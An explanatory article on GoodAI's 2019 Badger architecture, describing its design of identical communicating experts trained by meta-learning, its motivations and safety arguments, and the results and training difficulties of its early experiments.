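# GoodAI's Badger architecture: learning to learn through communication among identical experts

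## What GoodAI proposed in 2019 and why

In December 2019, the Prague company GoodAI made public Badger, a design for a learning system and a research programme around it. In this design, one artificial agent (a system that acts in some environment) consists of many small units that send each other messages. The units all run the same learned rules and differ only in their memories. GoodAI calls them experts, although they start out with no specialist knowledge.

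Marek Rosa, whose studio Keen Software House makes the video game Space Engineers, founded GoodAI in January 2014 with $10 million of his own money, according to GoodAI's company history. GoodAI began as a project inside the studio, and Rosa (2016) dates its public announcement to 7 July 2015. Its stated mission is to build safe general AI "as fast as possible", to benefit humanity and to understand the universe better. In *Marek Rosa*, an interview with the Czech initiative prg.ai, Rosa explained that a narrow AI is trained for one known task, whereas a general AI must adapt to tasks that nobody specified beforehand. He wanted to work on general AI from the first day, even if that meant being completely stuck for five years. Badger appeared almost six years after GoodAI was founded.

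### The proposal in plain terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. When the network runs, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input. Some networks carry part of their activations forward from one moment to the next as memory. A policy is a rule for what to do, given what one perceives and remembers. In a Badger agent, the policy is usually a neural network, so it is stored in the weights, while each expert's private memory, called its internal state, is stored in the activations.

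Suppose a catering company sends a new crew of cooks to a different kitchen each week. Every cook carries an identical teamwork handbook that says what to write down, whom to tell about a burnt sauce, and how to react when a guest complains. Each also has a notepad, which is blank on Monday. Nobody may change the handbook during the week, so the cooks keep what they learn about the kitchen in their notepads and pass it on by talking to each other. At the weekend, head office revises the handbook for the next crew based on how quickly this one became good.

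The handbook stands for the expert policy, and the notepads stand for the experts' internal states. The week in the kitchen is the inner loop, the agent's lifetime on a task, and the series of revisions is the outer loop. Head office wants crews that quickly learn to work in any kitchen, rather than a perfect menu for one. Training across many tasks to become good at learning new ones is called meta-learning. Head office eventually prints a final edition of the handbook, and GoodAI likewise planned to freeze the expert policy once it was found and leave all later learning to the experts' messages and memories.

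An engineer normally supplies the algorithm that a network uses to learn a task, such as gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. GoodAI meant to use such an algorithm only in the outer loop. After that, the exchange among experts would have to work as a learning algorithm that no engineer had written.

### The argument from brains and societies

In *BADGER*, the technical report that set out the design, Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019) start from complex adaptive systems, in which many parts form networks, communicate, adjust their own states and reach some shared goal. Their examples include human society and the brain, where neurons are the parts and synapses and neurotransmitters are the channels. They say people are born with the flexibility to train as specialists, rather than the ability to solve every task, and that this training draws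 on information distributed throughout society.

GoodAI's Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, observed that evolution gives people some very general predispositions and leaves them to learn most of what they know. They wanted an AI with the same division, but with predispositions hard-coded by programmers and the rest taught through a planned curriculum. By 2019, GoodAI was asking whether training could supply the predispositions too. Rosa (2019), in *GoodAI*, the blog post that announced Badger, asked what the building blocks of an agent that adapts its own structure might be, and whether meta-learning could find them.

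Rosa and colleagues proposed that all experts run the same policy because this limits what the outer loop can store. A single expert is too small to hold the solutions to all tasks, so the outer loop has to find a more general way for experts to coordinate, and the solutions themselves form between experts during the inner loop. If each expert had its own policy, the outer loop would most likely spread the task solutions across the policies, leaving little for the inner loop to learn. Rosa and colleagues left open the use of a few policies, provided there are fewer policies than experts. Brains and societies do not settle whether experts should be identical, since neurons come in many types and people differ a good deal.

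Some of these arguments are analogies, and others can be tested. Brains and societies do consist of communicating units, but so do many other systems, so the comparison does not favour any particular design. In the *Marek Rosa* interview, Rosa compares the shared policy to DNA, the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to a lifetime. This explains the scheme well but does not show that it works. One question at GoodAI's *Workshop on Collective Meta-Learning and the Benefits of Deliberation* (2020) started from the remark that humans are not made from general experts, since they come equipped with parts specialised for learning language, social interaction and vision. If so, the human example may support using several kinds of unit rather than identical experts.

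Participants in that workshop drew the line themselves. They called the biological and social picture "the dream" and the technical substrate "the reality", and they expected the dream to remain one for some time unless somebody solved the technical problems. They then wrote down benefits that an experiment could confirm or refute:

- A modular agent should handle tasks in which the number of inputs and outputs varies.
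- Extra experts should bring faster convergence or a more precise solution.
- A system with few outer-loop parameters relative to its inner-loop ones should generalise better.
- If some experts can stay inactive, the agent should forget less of what it learned earlier.

They also list drawbacks of modular systems. A single large network uses the same resources better and is easier to train, and someone or something has to work out how to divide the task among the modules.

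The capacity argument is also testable, and the first evidence went against it. Rosa and colleagues thought the policies they had trained so far most likely encoded very task-specific properties. This is perhaps unsurprising, because even a small policy can store the solution to a simple toy task. Limiting the policy's capacity can prevent this only if the training tasks are too varied for the policy to store all their solutions, so much depends on the choice of environments.

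### What GoodAI hoped would emerge

Fast adaptation comes first because it is the only property the outer loop was meant to reward directly. The agent should adapt quickly to a new task and also become quicker at adapting to new families of tasks. Rosa and colleagues expected the other properties to emerge if the training environments selected for them.

One of these was lifelong learning, in which an agent learns tasks one after another, keeping its old skills and using them to acquire new ones. Ordinary neural networks do this badly because training on a new task tends to overwrite old skills. Rosa and colleagues describe deployment as in practice an inner loop that runs forever, so a Badger agent that could not learn this way would be of limited use.

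They also expected the agent to grow by adding experts. Adding units to an ordinary trained network changes its weights and so invalidates the training. All experts in a Badger agent share one trained policy, so a new expert is a copy of an existing one. Each copy should add memory and computation, which the other experts could use by handing over part of their work, without more outer-loop training.

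Rosa and colleagues' boldest claim about generalisation was that an agent trained on optimisation, supervised and unsupervised tasks should cope with reinforcement learning without having met it in training. In supervised learning the system sees the right answers, in unsupervised learning it has only the data, and in reinforcement learning it acts and receives rewards. Researchers usually treat these as separate kinds of problem, but Rosa and colleagues regard them as points on a continuum. Their only support for the claim was one observation, in which an agent they had meant to train to copy its inputs instead learned to search for the answer using a hot/cold signal. That strategy is more general than the task required, but it falls short of transfer between types of problem.

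### The case for recursive self-improvement

A system improves itself recursively if each improvement helps it make the next. Rosa and colleagues thought Badger might be able to do this because all its experts have the same weights. Whatever makes one expert a specialist must therefore be in its internal state, so the one policy must be able to run many different strategies, depending on that state. If it can also run strategies that were useless in training and would help only on tasks outside the training set, the agent could form new strategies during its lifetime, and some of these might be better ways of learning.

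The second part of the argument is that adding experts increases the agent's memory without adding weights. If the policy has *W* weights and each of *n* experts keeps *s* numbers in its state, the agent's memory holds *n* × *s* numbers. With enough experts, the weights make up only a fraction of the total capacity. This leaves little space in the weights for memorising solutions to the training tasks, and much more in the experts' states for whatever the agent works out later. Similarly, a computer's processor stays the same while people keep writing better software for it, including better tools for writing software.

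The argument supports only the claim that self-improvement is possible in principle. It depends on a condition, which Rosa and colleagues word as "if this generalizes sufficiently", and it leaves room for better strategies without explaining why they would replace worse ones. They suggest that a specially designed loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, might favour better strategies, for instance by rewarding experts that organise themselves to speed up their own adaptation. Their next steps included finding evidence of recursive self-improvement and working out how to test for it. *Review of 2020 & Plans for 2021* (Rosa, 2021) still listed that evidence among the biggest challenges ahead, along with lifelong learning and a demonstration of learning inside the inner loop.

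### A report on unfinished work

In a disclaimer on the first page of their technical report, Rosa and colleagues described the work as preliminary and ongoing, and explained that they were releasing it to start a discussion, to recruit, and to inform anyone interested. Rosa wrote in the announcement that the research was "in its infancy", that the prototypes solved toy tasks, and that the main bottleneck was the number of hypotheses to test. GoodAI planned to hire ten researchers in 2020, and Rosa was doubling the company's annual funding. In its review of 2019, GoodAI added that it had filed a patent application for the core of the technology and strongly believed this to be the most likely route to general AI, although results on toy tasks are weak evidence for that belief.

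In an appendix, Rosa and colleagues also warned that training might never arrive at a proper expert policy, and that the outer loop could easily multiply the computation needed by 100 to 1,000. They argued that all meta-learning has this second problem, and that using 1,000 times the computation once would be worthwhile if it made everybody's later training 5% faster. This argument assumes a policy so general that everybody would want to use it, which is in doubt.

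A reader of the announcement objected that Badger was essentially a blackboard architecture, a design from the era of expert systems in which separate programs cooperate through a common store of data. Rosa answered that engineers wrote the coordination rules of such systems by hand, whereas Badger's outer loop would learn them. The same reader pointed out that somebody would still have to specify what the system optimises. Rosa agreed that this was true of the outer loop, where the criterion was the time needed to adapt to new tasks, but hoped that the learned policy would then create its own criteria.

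Badger is named after the honey badger. Members of the team had watched an internet video and then a BBC documentary about the animal, and later visited Stoffel, a famous honey badger in South Africa. They admired its ability to solve problems far outside its usual environment, and thought its tenacity was a good quality for a research team.

### The connection to safety

The 2019 report has no section on safety, but GoodAI's earlier framework included a safety argument for teaching an AI general skills step by step. Rosa and Feyereisl reasoned that such an AI would tend to pursue a new goal with the skills it already had, just as a child who can walk and open doors will try to reach the airport that way rather than learn to fly. They concluded that it should be less likely to find a harmful strategy than an AI trained on a single objective. They also planned a separate roadmap for safety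 and the longer-term future.

It is unclear how much of that argument applies to Badger. The argument relies on a teacher who knows which skills the system has, and in Badger the skills are supposed to arise from messages between experts. Rosa and colleagues expected it to be hard to tell whether a given pattern of communication was a simple skill, a way of learning, or a way of learning to learn. They wanted tests to cover the agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but they proposed this as a way to evaluate adaptation.

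GoodAI's other safety work dealt with institutions. In 2018 it ran a prize competition called Solving the AI Race. One of the problems it posed, according to GoodAI's *Round results*, was that developers may ignore or underestimate safety procedures to put AI to use faster. The competition drew 59 submissions and paid out $15,000, according to GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists*. This concern is in some tension with GoodAI's mission to build general AI as fast as possible. GoodAI did not always include the word "safe" when stating that mission, and Rosa's posts of 2016 and 2019 both omit it.

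Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer and a co-author of the Badger report, connected human values to the design of AI in *What kind of AGI do we want?* (2020). Afanasjeva argued that developers should build in curiosity and creativity from the outset, and doubted that people want an AI that always picks the most stable, most controllable or "the safest" solution. The essay proposes judging an agent by how well it adapts and how novel its behaviour is, neither of which would measure harm.

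In its June 2021 research roadmap, GoodAI (2021) included the word "safe" in its mission, which it hoped to achieve through research open to a wide community. It said this openness would speed up progress safely, and might later help prevent a monopoly on AI and ensure that humanity as a whole benefits. This argument is about who controls the technology, and would apply equally to any other architecture developed in the open. The roadmap also calls for agents that invent their own goals, but the argument for openness has no bearing on which goals they would invent.

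## How a Badger agent works

During a Badger agent's lifetime, every expert repeatedly runs the same small function, whose weights never change. The formulas here restate in symbols the procedure that Rosa and colleagues describe in prose.

### One step of the inner loop

Let π be the expert policy and θ its weights. Expert *i* has an internal state hᵢ, which is a list of numbers. One step of the inner loop then goes as follows:

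1. Observations and feedback arrive from outside. Usually only some experts receive them. Whatever reaches expert *i* is oᵢ, which is empty for an expert with no link to the environment.
2. Each expert collects the messages that other experts have sent it, Mᵢ. The topology, the pattern of which experts can send messages to which others, determines what Mᵢ contains.
3. Each expert runs the policy, which gives it a new state hᵢ′ and an outgoing message mᵢ:

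   (hᵢ′, mᵢ) = π(hᵢ, oᵢ, Mᵢ; θ)

4. The experts may repeat the exchange and the update several times. This is the communication stage, and it ends after a set number of rounds or when some condition holds, such as agreement among the experts. The condition can itself be learned.
5. The agent reads its output y from the states of some or all experts, and the environment responds with the observations and feedback for the next step.

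The outer loop looks for the θ that minimises

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ wₜ Lₜ(θ) ]

where Lₜ is the loss at step *t*, wₜ is the importance of that step, and E is the average over the training tasks. The choice of wₜ matters a good deal. If only the last step counts, the agent can guess wildly until then at no cost, whereas if every step counts, it does better to find the answer early. Rosa and colleagues trained agents both ways.

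The policy is normally a recurrent network, which carries activations forward as memory. Such networks have trouble keeping information over many steps, so Andersson (2020), in *Learning in Badger experts improves with episodic memory*, gave each expert an additional table. At every step the expert writes its input and state into a new row and reads back the rows that most resemble its current situation. When the table is full, new rows replace the oldest.

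Another problem is that an expert does its current calculations in the same memory that should hold what it has learned, so one may overwrite the other. In *Task Representation for Badger* (2020), GoodAI's Nicholas Guttenberg split the memory in two and wrote the update as (h′, a) = g(x, h, z, Φ), where x is the sensor input, a is the action, and Φ is the weights. The code z describes the task and changes slowly, while h is scratch space for fast calculations.

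### An illustration with three experts

This example uses a small version of the guessing game, GoodAI's standard test task. The numbers and the strategy are invented, and a trained agent might well find another strategy. Experts A, B and C must output three hidden numbers, 4, 7 and 2. Only A receives feedback, which is the sum of the three squared errors.

Suppose one expert raises its guess from 0 to 1 while the other two keep theirs. If its hidden number is *x*, its squared error drops from *x*² to (*x* − 1)², a fall of 2*x* − 1. The expert can therefore find *x* by adding one to the fall and halving the result.

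| Guess | Outputs of A, B, C | Error that A receives | What the experts can now store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 69 | The starting error |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 62 | A: the error fell by 7, so its number is 4 |
| 3 | 4, 0, 0 | 53 | The new error |
| 4 | 4, 1, 0 | 40 | B: the error fell by 13, so its number is 7 |
| 5 | 4, 7, 0 | 4 | The new error |
| 6 | 4, 7, 1 | 1 | C: the error fell by 3, so its number is 2 |
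| 7 | 4, 7, 2 | 0 | Nothing further |

For this to work, A has to pass the error on to B and C, because they have no other way to tell whether changing their guesses helped. The experts also have to take turns, so they need a signal for when one has finished. GoodAI's *Internal Badger Workshop* (2020) lists information exchange, coordination and control as the types of communication that Badger would probably need. Passing on the error is information exchange, and taking turns is coordination. If A did all the arithmetic and sent B and C their numbers, that would be control.

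At the end, the three internal states hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2. The weights contain only the procedure, which is to pass on the error, wait, try 1, compare and calculate. The same weights would also work for new hidden numbers. But if every training task had used 4, 7 and 2, the outer loop could have stored those numbers in the weights, and the experts would not have needed messages.

Engineers would not write this procedure into a real Badger agent. The agent has to work out which part of a system caused a change in the result, a problem called credit assignment. Rosa expected the outer loop to learn how to do this as well.

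### Counting weights and memory

GoodAI wanted the weights to have too little space to store the solutions to all tasks. Whether sharing one policy among the experts achieves this depends on how many weights the policy has. Suppose each expert has a state of 64 numbers, and its incoming and outgoing messages also have 64 numbers each. Ignoring observations, a single-layer policy that turns the state and incoming message into a new state and outgoing message needs 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights.

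| Experts | Numbers in memory | Weights with one shared policy | Weights with separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 16,384 | 49,152 |
| 100 | 6,400 | 16,384 | 1,638,400 |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 16,384 | 16,384,000 |

Because the experts share a policy, each additional expert adds only memory, which the agent fills during its lifetime, and not another 16,384 parameters in which the outer loop could store task solutions. Sharing also makes the search easier, as GoodAI pointed out in its 2021 roadmap, because the outer loop has fewer parameters to optimise.

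In this example, however, the memory exceeds the weights only above 256 experts, and GoodAI's prototypes in 2019 had reached about 100. Smaller experts improve the ratio of memory to weights, because weights grow with the square of a network's size while activations grow only in proportion to it. With states and messages of 8 numbers, the policy has 256 weights, and 100 experts hold 800 numbers in memory. Guttenberg also noted this difference in growth, and warned that if the experts are very powerful networks, training may write the solution to every task into their weights.

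At the internal workshop, GoodAI and its collaborators were still asking how to control what each loop learns. One suggestion was to limit the outer loop to building "a hollow brain" by preventing it from changing any parameter that acts directly on the task data.

Experts can be cloned because the formula for π does not depend on the number of experts, provided the agent condenses all incoming messages into a fixed-size summary, for instance by averaging them. A new expert can then run the existing weights immediately. Because the experts decide which others to exchange messages with, GoodAI thought an agent could in principle gain or lose experts while running.

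In *Benefits of modular approach*, Vítků (2020) tested identical experts on simulated robot arms, with one expert steering each segment towards a target. A single network for the whole arm could not handle a different number of segments because its input and output sizes were fixed. Experts with separate policies allowed extra segments, but it was unclear which weights to give the new experts. Vítků trained a shared policy on five-segment arms, then used the same weights on arms of other lengths.

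An agent can run with more experts, but it won't necessarily perform better with them. The workshop participants considered extensibility a strong benefit of Badger, but thought GoodAI might have to train for it explicitly.

### Making identical experts differ

The three-expert example doesn't work if B and C start with the same state. A differs from them because it receives the error, but B and C receive the same messages from A, so π gives them the same new state at every step. When B tries 1, so does C. The error falls by 16, and each wrongly calculates that its number is 8.5. B and C can never output different numbers, so the best they can do is output 4.5 each, the average of 7 and 2.

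Rosa and colleagues call this lack of diversity a clear challenge "right from the start", and had tried several remedies:

- Random initial states, so that the experts differ before any input arrives.
- Different inputs for different experts, for example one part of the observation each.
- An explicit identifier, such as a number, in each expert's input.
- Regularisation, an extra term in the training loss, here one that favours differences between experts.

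Each of these methods lets experts differ, but the experts still have to learn to use the difference. Identifiers are the most direct method, but they cause a problem when experts are cloned, because an agent trained with experts numbered 1 to 40 was never trained with a number 41. Random initial states avoid this problem, but the experts then have to work out their roles again in every task.

In *Trainability of Badger*, Šimánek (2020) studied the problem in Micro-Badger, a simple version in which every expert is a small recurrent network and the connections are random. The guessing game is also symmetric, since reducing the error in one number counts as much as reducing it in another, so nothing in the design or the task determines which expert should handle which number. Šimánek removed the symmetry by giving each expert's output a different weight in the agent's answer, but this forced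 the experts to differ instead of letting them learn to. Changing the formula for updating the state also helped, for reasons he could not explain.

Vítků also found that when the experts in the robot arms could not communicate, those with a shared policy ended up further from the target than those with separate policies. Vítků attributed this to the lack of communication and to the experts having no exact information about their position in the arm. Separate policies avoid the second problem because each is trained for one position.

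### Which experts exchange messages

GoodAI started by letting every expert send messages to every other expert. This takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections for *n* experts, or 9,900 for 100 experts and 999,000 for 1,000, so it soon becomes impractical. Rosa and colleagues had tried several alternatives by the end of 2019.

In one fixed topology, input experts sent signals to a hidden layer, which passed them to output experts. The hidden experts also had recurrent connections. Another fixed topology did not distinguish between these layers. Random topologies that keep changing during training force the outer loop to find a policy that works under almost any arrangement of connections. With random connections, some experts may never receive what they need, and Šimánek recommended strongly connected networks, in which a message from any expert can reach every other, through intermediaries if necessary.

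The ultimate goal was for the experts to choose their own topology while working on a task. GoodAI tried to achieve this with attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer networks behind today's language models. Each expert produces a query describing the information it needs and a key describing the information it has. The better a query matches another expert's key, the more of that expert's message gets through. Outputs can have keys too. In one prototype, each output had an address and experts sent values to the addresses that matched, so adding an output only meant adding an address. However, every query has to be compared with every key, so the number of operations again grows with the square of the number of experts.

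An experiment by Vítků suggests that more connections can also make an agent worse. He used branching robot arms in which each tip had its own target that only it could observe, so the tips had to pass this information to the other segments. Each expert averaged the messages it received. On arms with eight segments, experts did better when they received messages only from neighbouring segments than when they received them from every segment. Averaging over the whole arm mixes up the targets of different branches, while messages between neighbours keep them largely separate. On arms without branches, there was only one target to communicate, and the choice of connections made little difference.

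Limiting communication to neighbours requires knowing the arm's shape, so Vítků also tested a simple way to discover the connections. Before the task began, one segment at a time moved at random while the program recorded which other segments changed position. Each expert then received messages from the experts whose positions it could influence. This worked about as well as using the arm's actual shape, but an engineer had written the discovery procedure, and GoodAI wanted the topology to be learned.

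The workshop participants expected a successful topology to have dense clusters of experts with few connections between clusters. They also discussed the internet as a model, where local messages use few resources and distant ones are possible, but suspected that its routing would be too hard to learn and might have to be programmed. *Badger Architecture*, GoodAI's later statement of the principles, says that experts always learn locally, so that the resources the system needs grow only in proportion to its size.

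### Feedback and the training environment

GoodAI meant to use gradient descent only in the outer loop, so only the outer loop needs a proper loss function. Feedback in the inner loop is part of oᵢ, an input to the policy, and can take almost any informative form. Rosa and colleagues mention rewards, correct answers, gradients and the predicted outcomes of possible actions. The feedback only has to relate in some way to performance in the outer loop, because otherwise training would not favor a policy that uses it.

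GoodAI proposed training the agent in a minimum viable environment, the simplest one that would still force the outer loop to find a general policy. Training in the real world, or a realistic copy of it, would be far too slow. Engineers could build the minimum viable environment by hand, or let it grow harder as the agent improves, for instance by having agents compete against each other.

Rosa and colleagues based their hope for such an environment on human evolution. People can write programs and direct films, although their ancestors evolved without either, so an environment may not need to be as complex as the abilities it produces. They suggested that the basic requirements included communication in large groups, negotiation, imagining things that do not exist, and hands that can make tools. The example supports the idea that narrower demands can produce general abilities, but it gives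 less reason to think that the environment can be simple, since human ancestors evolved in the whole physical world, among other species and each other.

GoodAI had not found such an environment by 2020. At the internal workshop, participants acknowledged that a handwritten policy could solve their current tasks without communication between experts. In the example above, this would be possible if all three experts received the error and each had a fixed turn. Such tasks put little pressure on the outer loop to discover useful communication, which was supposed to be how the agent learned.

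### What was new in the design

Nearly all of Badger's components existed before 2019. Convolutional neural networks, long the standard tool for recognising images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so many units share weights but have different activations, much as Badger's experts do. However, these networks normally learn a new task by changing those weights, and their signals usually travel in one direction. Badger's experts instead learn with fixed weights and exchange messages back and forth.

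Learning with fixed weights also predates Badger. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained one recurrent network across many reinforcement learning tasks. At each step the network received the current observation, its last action, the reward, and whether the attempt had ended. It kept its activations from one attempt to the next, and training maximised the total reward over all attempts at a task. To do well, the network had to use the early attempts to identify the task. The weights thus came to hold a learning algorithm, while the activations stored its progress on the current task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can still divide this process into inner and outer stages of learning, even though there is only one network.

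Duan and colleagues tested the method on slot machines with unknown odds. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical method for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won less often than the index, 438.9 times compared with 463.7. This is good evidence that fixed weights can contain a useful learning algorithm, and everything else in Badger depends on that. A Badger agent with a single expert would be much the same kind of system. But enlarging the memory of one recurrent network means adding weights and training again, whereas Badger would add experts.

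Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018) also built systems from reusable parts in *Modular meta-learning*. They trained about ten small networks, each with its own weights, and combined them differently for each new task, for example by feeding the output of one into another. A search program written by an engineer tried small changes to the combination, kept those that reduced the error, and occasionally accepted one that increased it to avoid getting stuck. These networks are specialists from the start, whereas Badger's experts start out identical and would have to find the right arrangement themselves through their messages.

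The closest precedent for Badger's messages comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to act in one environment. Vítků's robots used CommNet, a 2016 model from this field in which agents share their weights and average each other's messages. Agents in this field may have conflicting goals and need not communicate, but Badger's experts are parts of one agent, share its goal, and interact with the environment only through a common boundary. Rosa and colleagues found little work on meta-learning in the field. They cite one exception, by Louis Kirsch and colleagues, which used several agents to learn a common loss function, but each agent had its own environment and the agents did not communicate.

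Badger's contribution was mainly to combine existing ideas. It put a learning algorithm in fixed weights, as in RL², and spread it over any number of identical units that communicate inside one agent. GoodAI later noted that Variable Shared Meta Learning, a method from Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, had a lot in common with Badger. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) still criticises learning in activations, and the similar ability of language models to learn from examples in their input, for lacking modularity. Its own method uses distinct modules and infers which of them a new task requires, which is closer to the approach of Alet and colleagues.

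## What the experiments found and why training was hard

Rosa and colleagues reported detailed results for one kind of task, the guessing game. Every game has new hidden numbers, so the agent has to find them during its lifetime. One version of the experiment used a fixed topology and the other used attention.

### The guessing game

In the fixed version, three experts had to find three numbers, but only one expert received the error, so the other two could adapt only through messages. When training rewarded only the last of 20 guesses, the agent learned to swing its outputs back and forth until they hit the target at step 20, but when training rewarded speed, it moved to the target as fast as it could and stayed there. These results are good evidence that experts with one shared policy can learn to pass on feedback and use it without changing their weights. The achievement is modest, though,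 because an engineer could easily write the seven-guess procedure from the earlier example by hand.

The attention version was the prototype in which outputs have addresses. These were eventually random in every game, so the agent had to discover its own outputs each time. Rosa and colleagues trained it in stages:

| Stage | Training | Hidden numbers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 10,000 batches, 50 games each | 3 | Fixed addresses, replaced every 2,000 batches |
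| 2 | Up to batch 150,000 | 3 | New random addresses in every game |
| 3 | 50,000 more batches | 6 | As in stage 2 |
| 4 | 100,000 more batches | 3 to 6, at random | 5 to 40 experts, at random |

If every batch held 50 games, this comes to 15 million games. After 50,000 batches, Rosa and colleagues also halved the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

They then tested the agent on up to ten hidden numbers. After stage 2 it did best on three, the number it had trained on, but on other counts it still beat both chance and an agent that outputs the average of the hidden numbers everywhere. After stage 4 it also did well on fewer numbers than it had trained on, and kept some of its ability up to ten. Its accuracy was lower outside the training range, but still better than if it had ignored the additional numbers.

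Without the first stage, the agent got stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves. It sent roughly the average of the hidden numbers to every output. If the first stage was too short, training could stall at a second local optimum, with a loss of about 0.3 for three numbers. Rosa and colleagues describe the first stage as overfitting to fixed addresses. So the agent reached a more general strategy only after the kind of memorising that Badger was meant to prevent.

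### What the 2019 results support

Rosa and colleagues listed evidence for four properties: learning with fixed weights, one-shot learning (learning from a single example), better performance with more experts, and generalisation to different numbers of inputs. The guessing game clearly supports the first, but it does not test one-shot learning because the agent gets many guesses. The attention experiment shows generalisation to different problem sizes, although it varied the number of outputs the agent had to control.

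The evidence on adding experts is weaker. Rosa and colleagues report, without showing the data, that extra experts can make training easier and that, on a related task, final performance kept improving with more experts than the agent had trained with. In the test with up to ten numbers, they compared their results only with chance and the average value, so it is also unclear whether a single recurrent network would have done better.

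GoodAI's researchers were open about most of these limits, including the toy tasks and the probably task-specific policies. Rosa called the prototypes "very basic proofs-of-concept" and released code for the attention experiment. The researchers had yet to test Badger on standard datasets or show that the experts solve tasks by interacting, rather than each expert's policy solving them directly. The lack of evidence for interaction is perhaps the most important gap, because the whole design depends on it.

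### Long chains of updates

The outer loop has to calculate how a weight affected the result after a long series of updates. Suppose an agent makes 20 guesses, with five rounds of messages before each. A correction from the last guess must pass back through 100 updates. If each update shrinks the correction by 10%, less than 0.003% of it reaches the beginning, and if each enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. All recurrent networks have this problem, but the communication stage adds more updates.

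The same updates also make training require more computation, because the outer loop multiplies the computation by the number of inner-loop and communication steps. For this reason, Rosa and colleagues estimate that training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary run. At 1,000 times, it would take 20,000 later runs of ordinary size, each using 5% less computation, to save as much as the training used.

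GoodAI's researchers also considered the objection that the search for an expert policy might be too large to succeed, since each building block is a whole neural network rather than a neuron. They answered that waiting for similar modules to emerge inside one large network might need even more computation. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects such modules to emerge, but it does not make Badger's own search any easier. They did not answer another objection, that separately trained policies, such as one for gradual learning and one for recognising images, might be impossible to merge.

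One remedy they suggested was evolutionary training, which does not send corrections back through the steps. It tries random variations of the weights, scores the resulting behaviour, and moves the weights towards the variations that score better. *Distributed Evolutionary Computation on Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Vítků, 2020) compared three such methods on standard control tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot with 6,536 weights, only OpenAI's method worked well when each variation got a single trial. Another method, CMA-ES, ran out of memory because it tracks how every pair of weights should vary together, which takes a table of about 43 million entries for a network of this size. With five trials per variation, however, CMA-ES learned very quickly.

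The most relevant test for Badger used a pendulum whose speed the network was not given, so it had to remember earlier positions. Most methods learned to swing the pendulum up but got stuck before learning to stop it. CMA-ES did considerably better once Vítků averaged 30 trials per variation. Vítků concluded that evolution was a competitive alternative to reinforcement learning, but none of these tests involved a Badger agent.

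### Learning plateaus

Badger agents usually needed many thousands of training iterations, and for long periods their error hardly changed. Šimánek studied these plateaus in Micro-Badger, the simplified version. The agent at first outputs only zeros, then outputs some other single number everywhere, and then learns to guess the hidden numbers one by one. On each plateau, the corrections are very small and the error drifts at random until training happens to move off the plateau.

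If the *N* hidden numbers are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², an agent that outputs only zeros has an expected mean squared error of σ². If it instead outputs the average of the current game's numbers everywhere, the expected error falls to σ²(1 − 1/*N*). That is a reduction of a third with three numbers but only 5% with 20, so leaving the first plateau reduces the error very little in a large game. To reduce it further, the agent has to produce different values at different outputs.

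Šimánek gives four explanations for the plateaus, which may all be true at once:

- In reinforcement learning, training often solves one part of a problem before it makes progress on the next, and Micro-Badger does the same with the hidden numbers.
- Each hidden number pulls the weights in its own direction, and these pulls can almost cancel out.
- Problems with many dimensions have a large number of saddle points, flat places where the error falls in some directions and rises in others. The more interchangeable parts there are, the more of these appear.
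- Squared error may be a poor measure of distance when there are many numbers.

Šimánek tested the last explanation on a single recurrent network by using absolute errors instead of squared ones. The network learned differently, but neither faster nor more accurately, so the choice of error measure is probably not the main problem. The evidence for the symmetry explanation is stronger, because the first plateau disappeared when he gave the experts' outputs different weights.

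He also measured mutual information, which is how much one expert's state reveals about another's. In a run with 14 experts and four hidden numbers, mutual information stayed level at first, then fell as the agent began to learn. Šimánek concluded that experts have to become more diverse before they can leave a plateau. The timing fits this, although the experts could also have become more diverse because they were learning. Another measure, of the information experts share, rose during training, both across the outer loop and within a single game. This suggests that the agent was using communication, even though the task could be solved without it.

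He found that in this task each new expert contributed less new information than the last, so beyond some number extra experts only slowed training down. This does not contradict what Rosa and colleagues saw, since their task and agent were different, but it means the benefit of adding experts depends on the task.

Micro-Badger also had trouble with larger games. Šimánek had Micro-Badger guess 41 points on a curve made of several waves, and it failed to learn until he reduced the number to 11. He wanted to know whether it would learn the slow waves first, as ordinary networks do in supervised learning. Researchers use that tendency to explain why those networks generalise so well. Micro-Badger learned the waves in a fairly random order.

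More recent work suggests that identical experts are only part of the explanation. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small Transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. During the plateau, about 80% of the outputs matched the next one, and the network's internal states at different positions became almost parallel. This happened even though a Transformer receives a label for every position and can therefore tell them apart from the start.

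These networks had difficulty learning where to direct their attention. When Gopalani and Hu supplied the final attention pattern in advance, the rest of the network learned quickly and without a noticeable plateau. They did not study Badger, but the version of Badger that used attention had a similar problem, because its experts had to learn which outputs to address. Fixed addresses may have helped by making addressing easier to learn first.

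### Follow-up experiments in 2020

GoodAI also tested whether an agent can store what it needs in activations. In one experiment, Guttenberg kept the weights of a network fixed and described each task by a code of 64 numbers, which the network received as an input. An evolutionary search then looked for the best code for each of four control tasks. Guttenberg compared a random network with one that he had trained to produce behaviour as varied as possible, without teaching it any of the tasks. Higher scores are better:

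| Task | Random network | Network trained for variety | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 15 | 120 | 200 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −350 | −96 | −42 |
| Walking on two legs | −5 | −42 | 200 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −270 | −220 | 300 |

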